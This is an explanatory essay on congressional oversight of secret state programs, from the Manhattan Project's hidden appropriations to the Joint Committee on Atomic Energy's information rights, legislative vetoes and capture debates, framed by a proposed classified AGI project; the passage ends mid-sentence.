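# How legislatures oversee secret state programs, from the atomic bomb to a classified AGI project

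## What does a legislature need in order to oversee a secret program?

Legislative oversight is how an elected assembly checks the way the executive branch spends money, carries out laws and uses its powers. In the United States, Congress does this mostly through its committees. Much of the process is public. Agencies publish budgets, officials testify at open hearings, and companies, newspapers and citizens complain when something goes wrong. But nuclear weapons programs, spying and some military research are secret, so Congress has to fund and supervise work that most of its members know nothing about. The modern form of this problem dates from the Second World War, when the Army ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs. The problem may return on a similar scale. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan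 Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work (Chessen and Martell, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025).

### Who may see a secret

The US government classifies information at three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage officials expect from its release. Presidents set most of these rules by executive order. A separate law covers atomic secrets, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. With that act, Congress kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information about the bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*.

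To read a classified document, an official needs a security clearance, which is a finding that the person is trustworthy, based on a background investigation. The official must also have a "need to know", which means that someone in charge of the information agrees that the official's job requires that document. Even a general with a Top Secret clearance may not read Top Secret documents that the job doesn't require.

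Members of Congress have access to secret information by virtue of their office and do not hold security clearances. This is because the Constitution lists the qualifications for a seat (age, citizenship and residence), and an executive that could vet legislators could pick its own overseers. House members do swear an oath of secrecy before they see classified material. Need-to-know still limits members' access, because the agency that holds a secret usually decides whom to brief, based mainly on committee membership. Staff get no access by virtue of office. They must obtain clearances from the executive branch, plus separate permission for the most closely held programs. A senator can therefore receive a highly technical briefing and have no aide who is allowed to discuss it.

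### Committees and their tools

Congress splits control of a program among different committees. Authorizing committees, such as Armed Services, write the law that establishes a program and its terms. The Appropriations Committees, one in each house, provide the money, in theory through twelve bills a year. Investigating committees look into misconduct and waste, often without control over either the law or the money. An agency can therefore satisfy one committee while another remains uninformed. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* recounts that the commission on the September 11, 2001 attacks urged Congress to change this arrangement for intelligence by creating either a joint committee of both houses or committees in each house that would combine the authorizing and appropriating powers.

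A legislature first needs information, because a committee cannot question a program it has never heard of. Congress can then cut a program's money or attach conditions to the money, and the Senate can refuse to confirm the officials who would run the program. Committees can issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. They can also request audits from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative agency that works for Congress, or take their concerns to the public.

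Of the things a legislature needs for oversight, publicity suffers most from secrecy. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a 2024 interview with the New York Times congressional reporter Catie Edmondson, gives a small example. After a 2020 briefing on the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Senator Mike Lee complained on television about how little officials had told him. He revealed nothing classified, and could publicly criticize only the quality of the briefing, a much narrower subject than the policy.

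### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave political scientists their standard terms for two ways Congress finds out about trouble. In "police patrol" oversight, a committee regularly monitors the executive branch to find out what is working and what is not, as Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes it. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress waits for somebody outside to complain and then turns its attention to the problem. Members have good reasons to prefer fire alarms. Patrols take time and win few votes, a point Brookings credits to the political scientist Morris Fiorina, while responding to an alarm can make headlines.

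The preference is only a tendency. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe alarms as coming from groups dissatisfied with an agency's decisions, but they also cite research in which committees spend considerable resources on monitoring. If Feinstein is right in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do, that effort is not wasted.

A secret program has few alarms, the outside complaints that alert members to a problem. A bad farm subsidy has farmers, rival growers, taxpayers' groups and local reporters to complain about it. A secret weapon has none of these, because the people it affects do not know it exists. Employees know something, but they risk prosecution if they talk, and each may have been shown only a fragment of the program. Contractors know more, but they profit from it. Neighbors see only fences and trucks. Congress is left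 with patrols, in which members look for problems themselves. Members already have the least incentive to do this kind of oversight, and closed hearings weaken that incentive because nobody outside will credit them for the work. If Congress wants regular news of a secret program, it probably has to impose a duty to report in advance, because it cannot count on anyone to prompt it to ask.

### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

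The Manhattan Project had no such duty. President Franklin Roosevelt approved the full-scale effort on December 28, 1942, based on a report by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, that report itemized about $500 million of an eventual investment of more than $2 billion. An early official estimate for the entire program, in a document from the National Security Archive, was about $400 million. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later counted $2.191 billion spent by the end of 1946, a fivefold overrun that an appropriations committee would normally ask about. Chessen and Martell put the annual cost at roughly 0.4 percent of national output, which would be $100 billion today.

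For the first year or so, nobody had to ask Congress for anything, because the War Department drew on money that Congress had already voted for the Army's engineers. Groves enforced compartmentalization, giving each person only the information their task required, and he applied it to legislators too. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, quotes his rule that no one should have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position." Members of Congress now see secrets by virtue of their office, which that rule forbade. Groves could hold legislators to it only while the money lasted. For the fiscal year that began in July 1944, the project needed at least $600 million in new funds (Edmondson gives the sum in that year's bill as $800 million), and Roosevelt told his officials to brief the leaders of both parties.

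On February 18, 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, met House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin in Rayburn's office. Stimson described the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the bomb's likely destructive power, and Marshall explained its place in Allied strategy. The three congressmen promised their support. In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators, with the War Department's budget officer in Marshall's place. The senators were Majority Leader Alben Barkley, Minority Leader Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee for military appropriations.

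The money went under two dull headings in the Army's budget, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production." Groves described the procedure in a 1962 account quoted in Pry (2010), *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*. Rayburn would learn in advance where the requests were in the bill and would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had discussed the matter with Stimson and Marshall, and that nobody should question those items. The procedure worked, and Edmondson found no challenge to the item in either house's floor debates on the 1944 bill.

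### The members who asked

Some members of Congress did hear worrying reports about the project. By February 1945 it employed about 120,000 people, and they wrote home. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson told Stimson that congressmen were hearing a good deal from constituents, including rumors of great waste and expensive housing. Patterson did much of the work of holding off Congress.

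As a senator, Harry Truman led a special committee on waste in the defense program. When the committee decided to inspect the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington, the War Department refused, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to leave the project alone until after the war. Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington State. The Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before it spread widely. Truman learned what the project was when he became president in April 1945.

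Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to put off. He often turned up at military sites, at his own expense, to look for waste. War Department officials talked him out of a trip to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in late 1943, but he raised the subject again in February 1945, when the department wanted more "Expediting Production" money. Patterson had just told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and had declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee didn't object, but Engel did. On February 24 Patterson and Groves met him in the office of John Taber, another Republican appropriator, and Patterson told the congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project. Engel answered that he had a duty to find out what the department was buying, and that he would demand an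 investigation unless he learned more.

Taber and a colleague suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this with some urgency because the spending bill was due on the House floor within days. Stimson and Taber then persuaded Engel to drop his objections in the House in return for a promised visit. In May, five members of the House Appropriations Committee, including Engel, spent two days at Oak Ridge under Groves's guidance. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, they came back convinced that the money was well spent. Edmondson, who warns that some of Groves's stories should be treated with caution, found no record of what Engel thought.

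The rumors had been about houses and roads, and the answer was mostly about them too. The questions of whether the bomb would work and whether the country should build it never came up, because nobody who could complain to a congressman knew to raise them.

### Seven leaders or four chairmen?

Accounts differ over who in Congress knew the secret. The Congressional Research Service reports one account from Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal's 1961 study of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), which Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear programs. According to them, the chairmen of the House and Senate Appropriations and Military Affairs Committees approved the hidden requests, knew of secret developments, and amounted to "an informal joint committee." Green and Rosenthal thought this practice might have been a precedent for the JCAE.

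The official history and Pry both list the seven names given above. Five were party leaders, and none was one of the four chairmen. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the National Counterintelligence Center's text shares its main headings with the security chapter of the Army's own history, from the Office of the Chief of Military History (1985), and may derive from it. But what Patterson wrote at the time also suggests that Stimson had not yet discussed the matter with the chairmen. He advised Stimson to consult the Speaker and leaders "with whom you have already discussed the matter," and also the chairmen of the Appropriations Committees.

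Patterson's memorandum also probably explains the other version. He and Marshall had testified off the record to the House subcommittee on military appropriations and had mentioned the project "in a general way." So a wider group of appropriators knew that a very large secret project existed and roughly what it cost, but not what it was. Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall had asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and requested that nobody ask why, and that the committee had then wondered whether a billion would be enough. The story sounds polished, but it is consistent with Patterson's account. Green and Rosenthal seem to have merged this wider group with the seven who knew about the bomb.

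The better evidence suggests that the War Department confided mainly in legislators who could keep their chambers quiet, and left out most of those whose job was to examine a program. Bush defended the result in 1949, writing that Congress had put billions into the bomb because members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. His explanation is persuasive, but oversight based on trust gives nobody a way to discover that the trust was a mistake. The arrangement also failed to keep the secret from Soviet spies at the Los Alamos laboratory, who learned far more about the bomb than all but a handful of the 531 members of Congress. Aftergood (2014) counts more than 1,500 leak investigations on the project. Congress had one near miss. Rayburn later described catching a briefed colleague talking to a reporter, whom he persuaded not to publish.

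### Four tests

Aftergood regards the Manhattan Project, with its hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress, as the template for later secret programs. Four questions help judge the arrangements that followed.

Oversight depends on how many legislators the executive tells and what positions they hold. Seven leaders with no committee to support them can approve a program but can hardly inspect it.

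A legislature needs to learn of a secret program while it can still realistically refuse to fund it. House leaders heard about the atomic bomb almost fourteen months after Roosevelt's decision to build it, and the senators about four months after that. Construction of the plants was well under way by the summer of 1943, so a refusal in 1944 would have meant abandoning them half-built. The Army briefed the legislators only because it had run short of money it could spend without asking Congress.

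Legislators need expert advice from people independent of the program. Thomas wrote in his memoirs that he had never heard the word "fission" before the briefing. One of the senators was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Bush explained the science to them, and he was also the one asking for the money. Independent advisers might have found things to ask about. The physicist Leo Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. His complaint bore directly on how well the Army was running the project, but no legislator was in a position to hear it while it could still have made a difference.

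Legislators need to be able to act on what they know. The seven legislators could in principle have withheld the money, but they could not have told their colleagues why. Engel knew much less, but he got his cost figures and his tour because he was ready to make trouble on the House floor in the week the War Department needed its bill passed.

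## What powers did the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy have?

The seven legislators who knew about the atomic bomb in 1944 had no committee, no experts of their own and no legal right to information. Congress provided all three within a year of Hiroshima by creating the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), which lasted until 1977. Green and Rosenthal, whose study the Congressional Research Service draws on, called it probably the most powerful committee in the nation's history.

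In September 1945 Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee to study atomic energy. The Senate agreed, but the House dropped the idea because President Truman's allies there wanted to keep the subject in existing committees. The War Department drafted a bill that would have kept atomic energy under military influence, run by a powerful commission. Truman backed the bill, then privately withdrew his support when the White House saw that it gave him little power to dismiss the commissioners. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote a rival bill. It put a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of the program and created a joint committee of Congress to oversee it. The House passed McMahon's bill 256 to 79, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946.

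Members of both houses said little about the joint committee and argued instead over patents, the role of private business and whether the AEC could keep secrets. Representative Clare Boothe Luce described colleagues as torn between distaste for the AEC's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for the country's safety without them. That unease may explain why they accepted such a powerful oversight committee.

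### One committee for two houses

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the JCAE nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group, so no party could hold more than ten of the eighteen seats. Motions needed a majority of the whole committee, so ten votes were enough even if nine came from senators. The act did not specify which house would supply the chairman. Senators held the post until 1953, when it began to alternate between the two houses.

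Party leaders usually chose senior members, including some from the armed services and foreign affairs committees. Members had no term limits and kept their other assignments, so turnover was low and they had years to learn a technical subject.

All bills relating mainly to the AEC or to atomic energy went to the JCAE, the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could send bills to the floor. Normally a House committee and a Senate committee write separate bills, and a conference committee of negotiators from both houses settles the differences. The JCAE sent matching bills and identical reports to both houses. If the houses then amended them differently, JCAE members negotiated for both sides. Only four of the AEC's annual authorization bills needed a conference committee.

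Using a single joint committee was fast, but it removed the safeguard of having separate House and Senate committees examine a doubtful project. Green and Rosenthal observed that the JCAE presented Congress with a single finished product instead of a choice between alternatives, and that few members outside the committee knew enough about atomic energy to challenge it.

### "Fully and currently informed"

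The 1946 act required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities, whether or not anyone asked. The committee insisted that "currently" meant hearing about matters while they were still pending, when it could influence the result. The duty also had the force of law. A 1975 Congressional Research Service memorandum suggested that the AEC might have ignored the same words in a mere resolution of Congress.

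The committee still had to enforce the duty to keep it informed. Sterling Cole, a New York Republican who was chairman in 1953 and 1954, learned during his term that a report to the United Nations contained unpublished figures on radiation levels. In a committee letter, he asked for a copy, the reasons for the release and an explanation of why nobody had officially told the committee.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, *Public Law 703* (1954), widened the duty to inform the committee. The Defense Department now had to keep the committee fully and currently informed about the department's work on atomic energy. Other agencies had to supply any information about atomic energy that the committee requested. This obligation was weaker because the committee had to know what to request.

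The committee could hold closed hearings on information its staff brought to it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paper *Briefing of JCAE* (1960) describes a closed hearing on December 9, 1960, at which officials from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the State Department testified. Senator Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat and then the committee's chairman, had called the hearing after staff members told him about significant new information. The AEC's representatives attended as the committee's guests.

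The JCAE averaged about 20 staff members, when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. It organized them loosely into military, civilian and legal groups. It could also use the "services, information, facilities, and personnel" of government departments, including the AEC. Green and Rosenthal called the result a "legislative-administrative hybrid" in which executive privilege, the president's claimed right to withhold information, had almost no meaning. Borrowed experts brought detailed knowledge but still worked for the agencies that lent them, so the committee had to rely mainly on its own employees for advice independent of the program.

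The 1954 act also let the JCAE classify information that originated within the committee, keep its files under its own security rules, and authorize members and staff to carry firearms on committee business. According to the Congressional Research Service, the classification power helped the committee keep atomic information from the rest of Congress.

The reporting standard remained in force after Congress abolished the JCAE in 1977. *Public Law 95-110* (1977) directed the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over much of the AEC's work, to keep the responsible committees of each house "fully and currently informed."

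### From spectator to policymaker

From 1947 to 1949 the committee was relatively passive. One reason was that the 1946 act authorized whatever sums "may be necessary" with no end date, so the AEC needed yearly approval only from the Appropriations Committees. The JCAE mostly defended the agency against them. It once won a budget compromise for the AEC by keeping the Senate in session until dawn on the day before a scheduled adjournment.

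In late 1949 the committee began pressing a cautious AEC to expand its programs, and Congress later gave the committee a regular way to apply that pressure. The 1954 act ended the standing authorization for land purchases and new plants, so each of these needed a bill from the committee. Congress broadened the requirement in 1957 and extended it to all AEC activities in 1963. Officials therefore had to explain their plans to the committee every year, in open and closed hearings. From 1957 the committee used these bills to start projects that the executive branch opposed. It settled most disagreements with officials before a bill reached the floor, where other members of Congress rarely changed it.

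The committee never controlled appropriations. From 1951, up to three of its senators sat with the Senate Appropriations Committee when it considered atomic energy. House members of the JCAE repeatedly asked for the same arrangement but never got it. Observers said the House Appropriations Committee regarded the JCAE as an "irresponsible newcomer."

The committee's senators also gained leverage by holding the hearings on new AEC commissioners. In June 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower nominated John McCone to the seat of the AEC's departing chairman, Lewis Strauss. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1958) announced a public hearing for July 2. McCone assured the senators, in public and in private, that he shared their view of how to run the AEC. H.L. Nieburg found in a 1962 study that McCone then repeatedly sided with the committee, even against Eisenhower's budget policies.

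By 1960 it was hard to tell which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained of "only a shadowy and blurred understanding" of the division. Some of the committee's influence rested on custom alone. It expected the final say over reorganizations of the AEC's staff until 1973, when a new AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized the staff without its approval. The members disagreed about whether to object, and Ray prevailed.

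### Thirty days before the committee

A legislative veto is a clause in a law that lets Congress, one house or even a committee cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. Its use spread during the Second World War as part of a bargain, which the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005) illustrates with the Navy's purchases of land. Congress could not vote on every wartime site, but it did not want to leave the decisions entirely to the Navy. In 1943 Navy Secretary Frank Knox promised that his department would "come into agreement" with the naval committees before committing to a purchase, and in 1944 Congress wrote that phrase into law.

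Carl Vinson, who led the House side of these arrangements, argued that they saved money. He cited a $30 million aircraft engine plant that the Navy dropped after his committee asked for a second look and the Navy found existing factories that could do the work. In May 1951 Truman vetoed a bill extending the arrangements to the other services, complaining that Congress was drifting into administering the laws. The House voted 312 to 68 to override the veto. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat who sat on the JCAE and later chaired it, was among those who argued that Congress had no right to administer the laws it passed.

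The JCAE got a similar hold on the AEC in the same year. The AEC had to submit any proposal to exchange restricted atomic data with another country to the committee and wait 30 days while Congress was in session. In 1954 Congress applied 30-day waits to agreements for nuclear cooperation with other countries, additions to the list of controlled nuclear materials, and long-term electricity contracts for three AEC installations. Days when either house had adjourned for more than three days didn't count, so a proposal sent shortly before a long recess could wait for months. The committee could shorten the wait for materials and electricity contracts by written resolution, but not the wait for foreign agreements.

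The Congressional Research Service, following Green and Rosenthal, calls these provisions legislative vetoes. That name is too strong for the 1954 clauses, which gave the committee notice of a proposal and time to object, but no vote to cancel the AEC's decision. An objection carried weight because the same members could write a law against the proposal, hold up the AEC's construction bill or question its next nominee. The committee often got its way without formal action.

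Anderson (1956), the committee's chairman, applied this kind of pressure in a July 27 letter to Eisenhower that raised the committee's concern about exchanges of restricted data under the cooperation agreements. He exempted the design of a "package power" reactor, which had immediate nonmilitary uses, and accepted that the negotiators had relied in good faith on the Attorney General's legal opinion.

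The committee's reviews could also give outsiders a hearing. In the spring and early summer of 1959, the United States made agreements with Britain, France and five other allies to share information on the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1959) reports that William Davidon, who chaired the group's Chicago chapter, testified against the agreements before a JCAE subcommittee on July 2. People outside the government could object because the existence of the agreements was public, even though the weapons information was secret.

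### What *INS v. Chadha* changed

An immigration case led the Supreme Court to end the legislative veto. Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974. The law allowed either house of Congress to overrule such a decision, and in December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people. It acted without debate or a recorded vote, and members had no printed copy of the resolution.

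In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a six-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the House's veto was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the veto was an act of lawmaking because it changed the legal rights of a person outside the legislature. To make law, the Constitution requires both houses to pass a measure and send it to the president to sign or reject. The House had acted alone and had sent nothing to the president. Two weeks later the Court also struck down a veto that required both houses, because it still left out the president. A veto by a single committee is unconstitutional for both reasons, since it requires neither passage by both houses nor submission to the president.

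Justice Byron White objected in dissent that the ruling left Congress with a bad choice between trying to write laws detailed enough for every circumstance and handing its lawmaking power to the executive branch.

The majority in *INS v. Chadha* described with approval a "report and wait" law, under which an executive proposal takes effect only after Congress has had time to study it. Congress used such a period in 1973 to halt proposed rules of evidence for the federal courts, which it later revised. The waiting periods in the 1954 act would therefore probably be lawful today. The clause that let the committee shorten some of them is more doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) finds the law unsettled on whether Congress may lengthen a waiting period without passing a statute, and a committee resolution that shortens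 one raises a similar question.

A waiting period gives Congress much less control than a legislative veto did. To block a proposal, Congress must now pass a law before the period ends. The president can veto that law, and is likely to if the proposal came from the administration, so opponents may need two-thirds of both houses, whereas a majority of one house was once enough. The waiting period still helps Congress oversee a secret program, because legislators learn of a decision before officials carry it out. They can question those officials, bargain over changes or threaten to cut next year's funding.

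That last threat works because agencies depend on the same committees for money, so they often comply with vetoes that are unenforceable. The Congressional Research Service found in 2005 that some agencies' own budget manuals required committee approval before officials moved certain funds within an account. Congress enacted nearly 1,000 more of these vetoes between the *Chadha* decision and the end of 2013.

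### Senator Symington joins the committee

The JCAE's access to secrets did little to inform other members of Congress, even powerful ones. Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, was a senior member of both the Armed Services and the Foreign Relations Committees. When his Foreign Relations subcommittee asked where the United States kept atomic weapons overseas, the military refused to answer. Symington obtained a seat on the JCAE in 1971, in part to get such information. According to a 1973 New York Times report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he had served on Armed Services for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had, where they were or how the Pentagon bought them.

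Symington's experience is strong evidence that the duty to inform worked for the JCAE but for almost nobody else. The Foreign Relations Committee had to judge alliances and treaties without knowing which countries had American bombs on their soil. Once inside the JCAE, Symington was shocked by its closeness to the AEC and the Pentagon, and by the influence of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program.

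The committee later moved to share a little more with the rest of Congress. A bill in the files of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library would have required the JCAE to report to Congress by June 30 each year. Hosmer said the purpose was to keep all members adequately informed about nuclear weapons and the international side of atomic energy.

### Anderson against Strauss

The most serious challenge to the committee's right to information came from Strauss, who became chairman of the AEC in 1953. He was also Eisenhower's personal adviser on atomic energy, and he refused to give the committee some information because he thought disclosure would compromise his confidential advice to the president. The law made no exception for an AEC chairman who also advised the president. Anderson believed that Congress must take part in the work of executive agencies, and he accused Strauss of deliberately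 evading the duty to keep the committee informed.

Personal dislike made the dispute worse. Time's *The Strauss Affair* (1959) recounts attempts at reconciliation, including a 1955 visit by Anderson and his wife to Strauss's Virginia cattle farm. The final break came early in 1956, when Strauss spoke to newspaper executives in New Mexico at Anderson's invitation. He told them that people who complained about the AEC's secrecy had "a limited understanding of what is involved."

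The committee had no quick way to make Strauss comply. It could issue subpoenas, but these are of limited use to members who do not know which documents exist. On its face, the 1954 act made it a crime to willfully violate any of its provisions, punishable by up to two years in prison. But only the Attorney General, who served the same president as Strauss, could bring a case.

Strauss declined another term in 1958, and Eisenhower later nominated him as Secretary of Commerce. Anderson attended most of the hearings, although he did not sit on the Senate Commerce Committee, which held them. According to Time, he testified with a 42-page attack that accused Strauss of "deception" and "unqualified falsehoods," then sat behind Senator Gale McGee to supply him with questions. He also carried a tally of how each senator was likely to vote.

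Withholding information was only part of the case against Strauss. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes that his disdainful answers alienated members of the Commerce Committee, and Time reported that neither he nor Anderson could name a specific cause for their feud. The Senate rejected him in June 1959 by 49 votes to 46. He had left the AEC a year earlier, so his defeat could serve as a warning to later chairmen, but it came too late to help the committee with any decision he had kept from it.

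## Why did the atomic energy committee become an advocate, and why was it abolished?

Critics eventually described the JCAE as captured, meaning that it had come to serve the interests of what it oversaw. Anderson's campaign against Strauss is hard to reconcile with that charge. A captured committee would protect the AEC's budget, side with the agency against outside critics and follow its lead on policy. The JCAE regularly protected the budget, but it was sometimes the AEC's sharpest critic on safety, and it usually led the agency on the size and pace of the nuclear program.

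### A committee with a mission

Green and Rosenthal concluded in their 1961 study that the committee's most unusual feature was its "positive sense of mission." The Congressional Research Service explains that the committee's members believed in nuclear power, agreed on definite objectives and worked for specific policies to reach them.

The committee's mission also covered weapons. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American officials argued over whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The AEC's scientific advisers and most of its commissioners opposed it. Holifield and other members of Congress pushed for it, and Truman approved the work in January 1950. Nieburg's 1962 study mentions that the committee received credit for the decision. That is probably too generous, because *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of nuclear regulation,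 also gives Strauss a large role. Still, the members who pressed for the bomb were opposing most of the commissioners they oversaw. Nieburg's study also reports that the committee got credit for saving the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, from hostile admirals. That early support helps explain the closeness to Rickover that shocked Symington two decades later.

The committee's usual complaint about civilian power was also that the AEC moved too slowly, according to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a hostile account. In 1956 the committee's Democrats backed the Gore-Holifield bill, which would have directed the AEC to build and run six prototype power reactors. The Eisenhower administration wanted private companies to do this instead, and the House narrowly defeated the bill.

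The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy refused to accept budget ceilings that ruled out programs it wanted. In August 1957, during the feud with Strauss, it reminded him by letter of its members' part in "obtaining and restoring necessary AEC funds." Green and Rosenthal thought that if Congress had used ordinary committees, the country would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology. A committee that had fought for the money was badly placed to judge whether the extra spending was worthwhile.

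### A reactor on Lake Erie

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, president of the electric utility Detroit Edison, applied to build a breeder reactor, which would make at least as much nuclear fuel as it consumed. The site was in Michigan, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The design was well beyond anything then in operation, and the core of the AEC's own small experimental breeder had partly melted during a test two months earlier. On June 6 the AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public.

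The AEC did not pass this report to the JCAE, despite its duty to keep the committee fully and currently informed. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the news got out through Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss. On June 29 Murray read the experts' conclusions to a House Appropriations subcommittee to support his request for more reactor research money, and he told Anderson about the report the same day. When Anderson asked for a copy, the other commissioners sent one but asked the committee to keep it "administratively confidential," and the committee sent it back. Anderson argued that people living near reactors should know about the hazards, and he told Michigan's governor what the experts had found.

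In early August the AEC approved a construction permit by three votes to one, on condition that the company solve the safety problems before running the reactor. Anderson accused the agency of "star chamber" proceedings. He and Holifield both proposed separating the AEC's regulators from its promoters, which Congress did eighteen years later. In 1957 the committee obtained a law requiring more formal and open licensing procedures.

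A captured committee would hardly have behaved this way, although the members' motives were mixed. It was an election year, Anderson disliked Strauss, and the Gore-Holifield bill had just failed, so the Democrats had reasons to embarrass an administration that preferred private reactors. The committee was also eager to promote atomic power, which no public-interest groups were yet actively opposing. The episode also exposed a weakness in the duty to inform, since the committee learned of the safety report only because a dissenting commissioner mentioned it while asking a different committee for money.

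### Holifield and the fallout hearings

In the 1950s, far more people worried about radioactive fallout from weapons tests than about reactors. Holifield, who had left high school without a diploma and run a menswear shop before he entered Congress, had taught himself a good deal about atomic energy. He announced open hearings for May and June in a letter asking for the AEC's cooperation (Holifield, 1957, *The Nature of Radioactive Fallout and Its Effects on Man*).

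Scientists at the hearings agreed that even small doses of radiation caused some genetic damage, but disagreed about whether small doses could also cause cancer and whether fallout came down evenly around the world. Several criticized the AEC. The physicist Ralph Lapp accused its officials of "reckless or unsubstantiated statements," including a 1955 claim that fallout would have to increase "by a million" to do harm. Walter Selove, speaking for the Federation of American Scientists, wanted independent scientists to assess the danger, because an agency that developed weapons might understate it. Holifield then wrote in the *Saturday Review* that the AEC's approach amounted to a party line of "play it down." The committee distributed about 20,000 copies of the transcripts within two years.

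By the time Holifield held new hearings in May 1959, he had come to agree with the AEC that existing fallout was not a significant threat to health. He wrote privately that he would not be stampeded by "extreme statements of the alarmists." Most of the scientists at the hearings had reached the same conclusion about existing levels, so he may have followed the evidence, even though his change of view looks like capture. Unlike the AEC, he said he was "deeply concerned" about the effects of further tests.

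The committee continued to hear critics in the 1960s. Elizabeth Hogan, who later co-wrote a book attacking nuclear power, testified at hearings on reactor licensing. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1967) then sent the AEC a letter she had written and asked for the agency's comments. This may have been routine, but it left the AEC to respond to criticism of itself.

### Who captured whom?

Power Magazine describes an "iron triangle" of the AEC, the nuclear industry and the committee that excluded the president's administration. People's careers are evidence of this. James Ramey was the committee's staff director when it demanded the report on the Michigan reactor. President John F. Kennedy nominated him to the AEC in 1962, and he became one of its most powerful commissioners. Holifield lobbied for General Electric, a major AEC contractor, after he left Congress. The committee, the AEC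 and the industry also agreed in 1956 on a plan for limited government help with insuring reactors against accidents. Without that help, companies might have abandoned their plans to build reactors.

The magazine adds that members steered AEC money to their own states and districts. Green and Rosenthal saw less of this. They found that members looked after their constituencies when the AEC awarded contracts, but that the committee, whose members came from across the country, seldom split along regional lines.

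None of this shows that the AEC was in charge. One reference work quoted by the Congressional Research Service describes the agency as reduced to an "operating board" under the policy guidance of Congress. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The peculiar politics of nuclear power* (1982) calls the relationship symbiotic and the committee "aggressive and expansionist." If either side captured the other, the committee captured the agency, but they are better described as allies who both believed in the program. The usual remedies for a captured overseer are to give it more power, better information and its own expert staff. The JCAE had all three and used them to expand the program.

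The same enthusiasm made the committee unusually well informed. In 1952 the AEC employed about 6,700 people and its contractors about 135,000 (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). Following an operation that large took years of work, which members who cared about the subject were willing to do. The committee also published studies and hearings, which Mazuzan and Walker consider a valuable public source on a fast-changing field. In 2004 the Congressional Research Service judged that the information and attention the committee demanded from the executive branch arguably had no equivalent.

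The committee's expertise and advocacy came from the same source, so it is hard to keep one without the other. The members best able to question whether the country needed another reactor or type of bomb had usually already decided that it did.

### How the committee lost its monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the AEC responsible for both promoting commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. The conflict attracted little notice while there were few reactors. In the 1960s, utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers at almost the same time as environmentalism became a major political issue. Walker describes how overwhelming public acceptance of nuclear power early in the decade had given way to growing skepticism by its end. By the early 1970s the doubts had spread to the committee. Some members wanted to turn it into a joint committee on all forms of energy, and others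 resisted.

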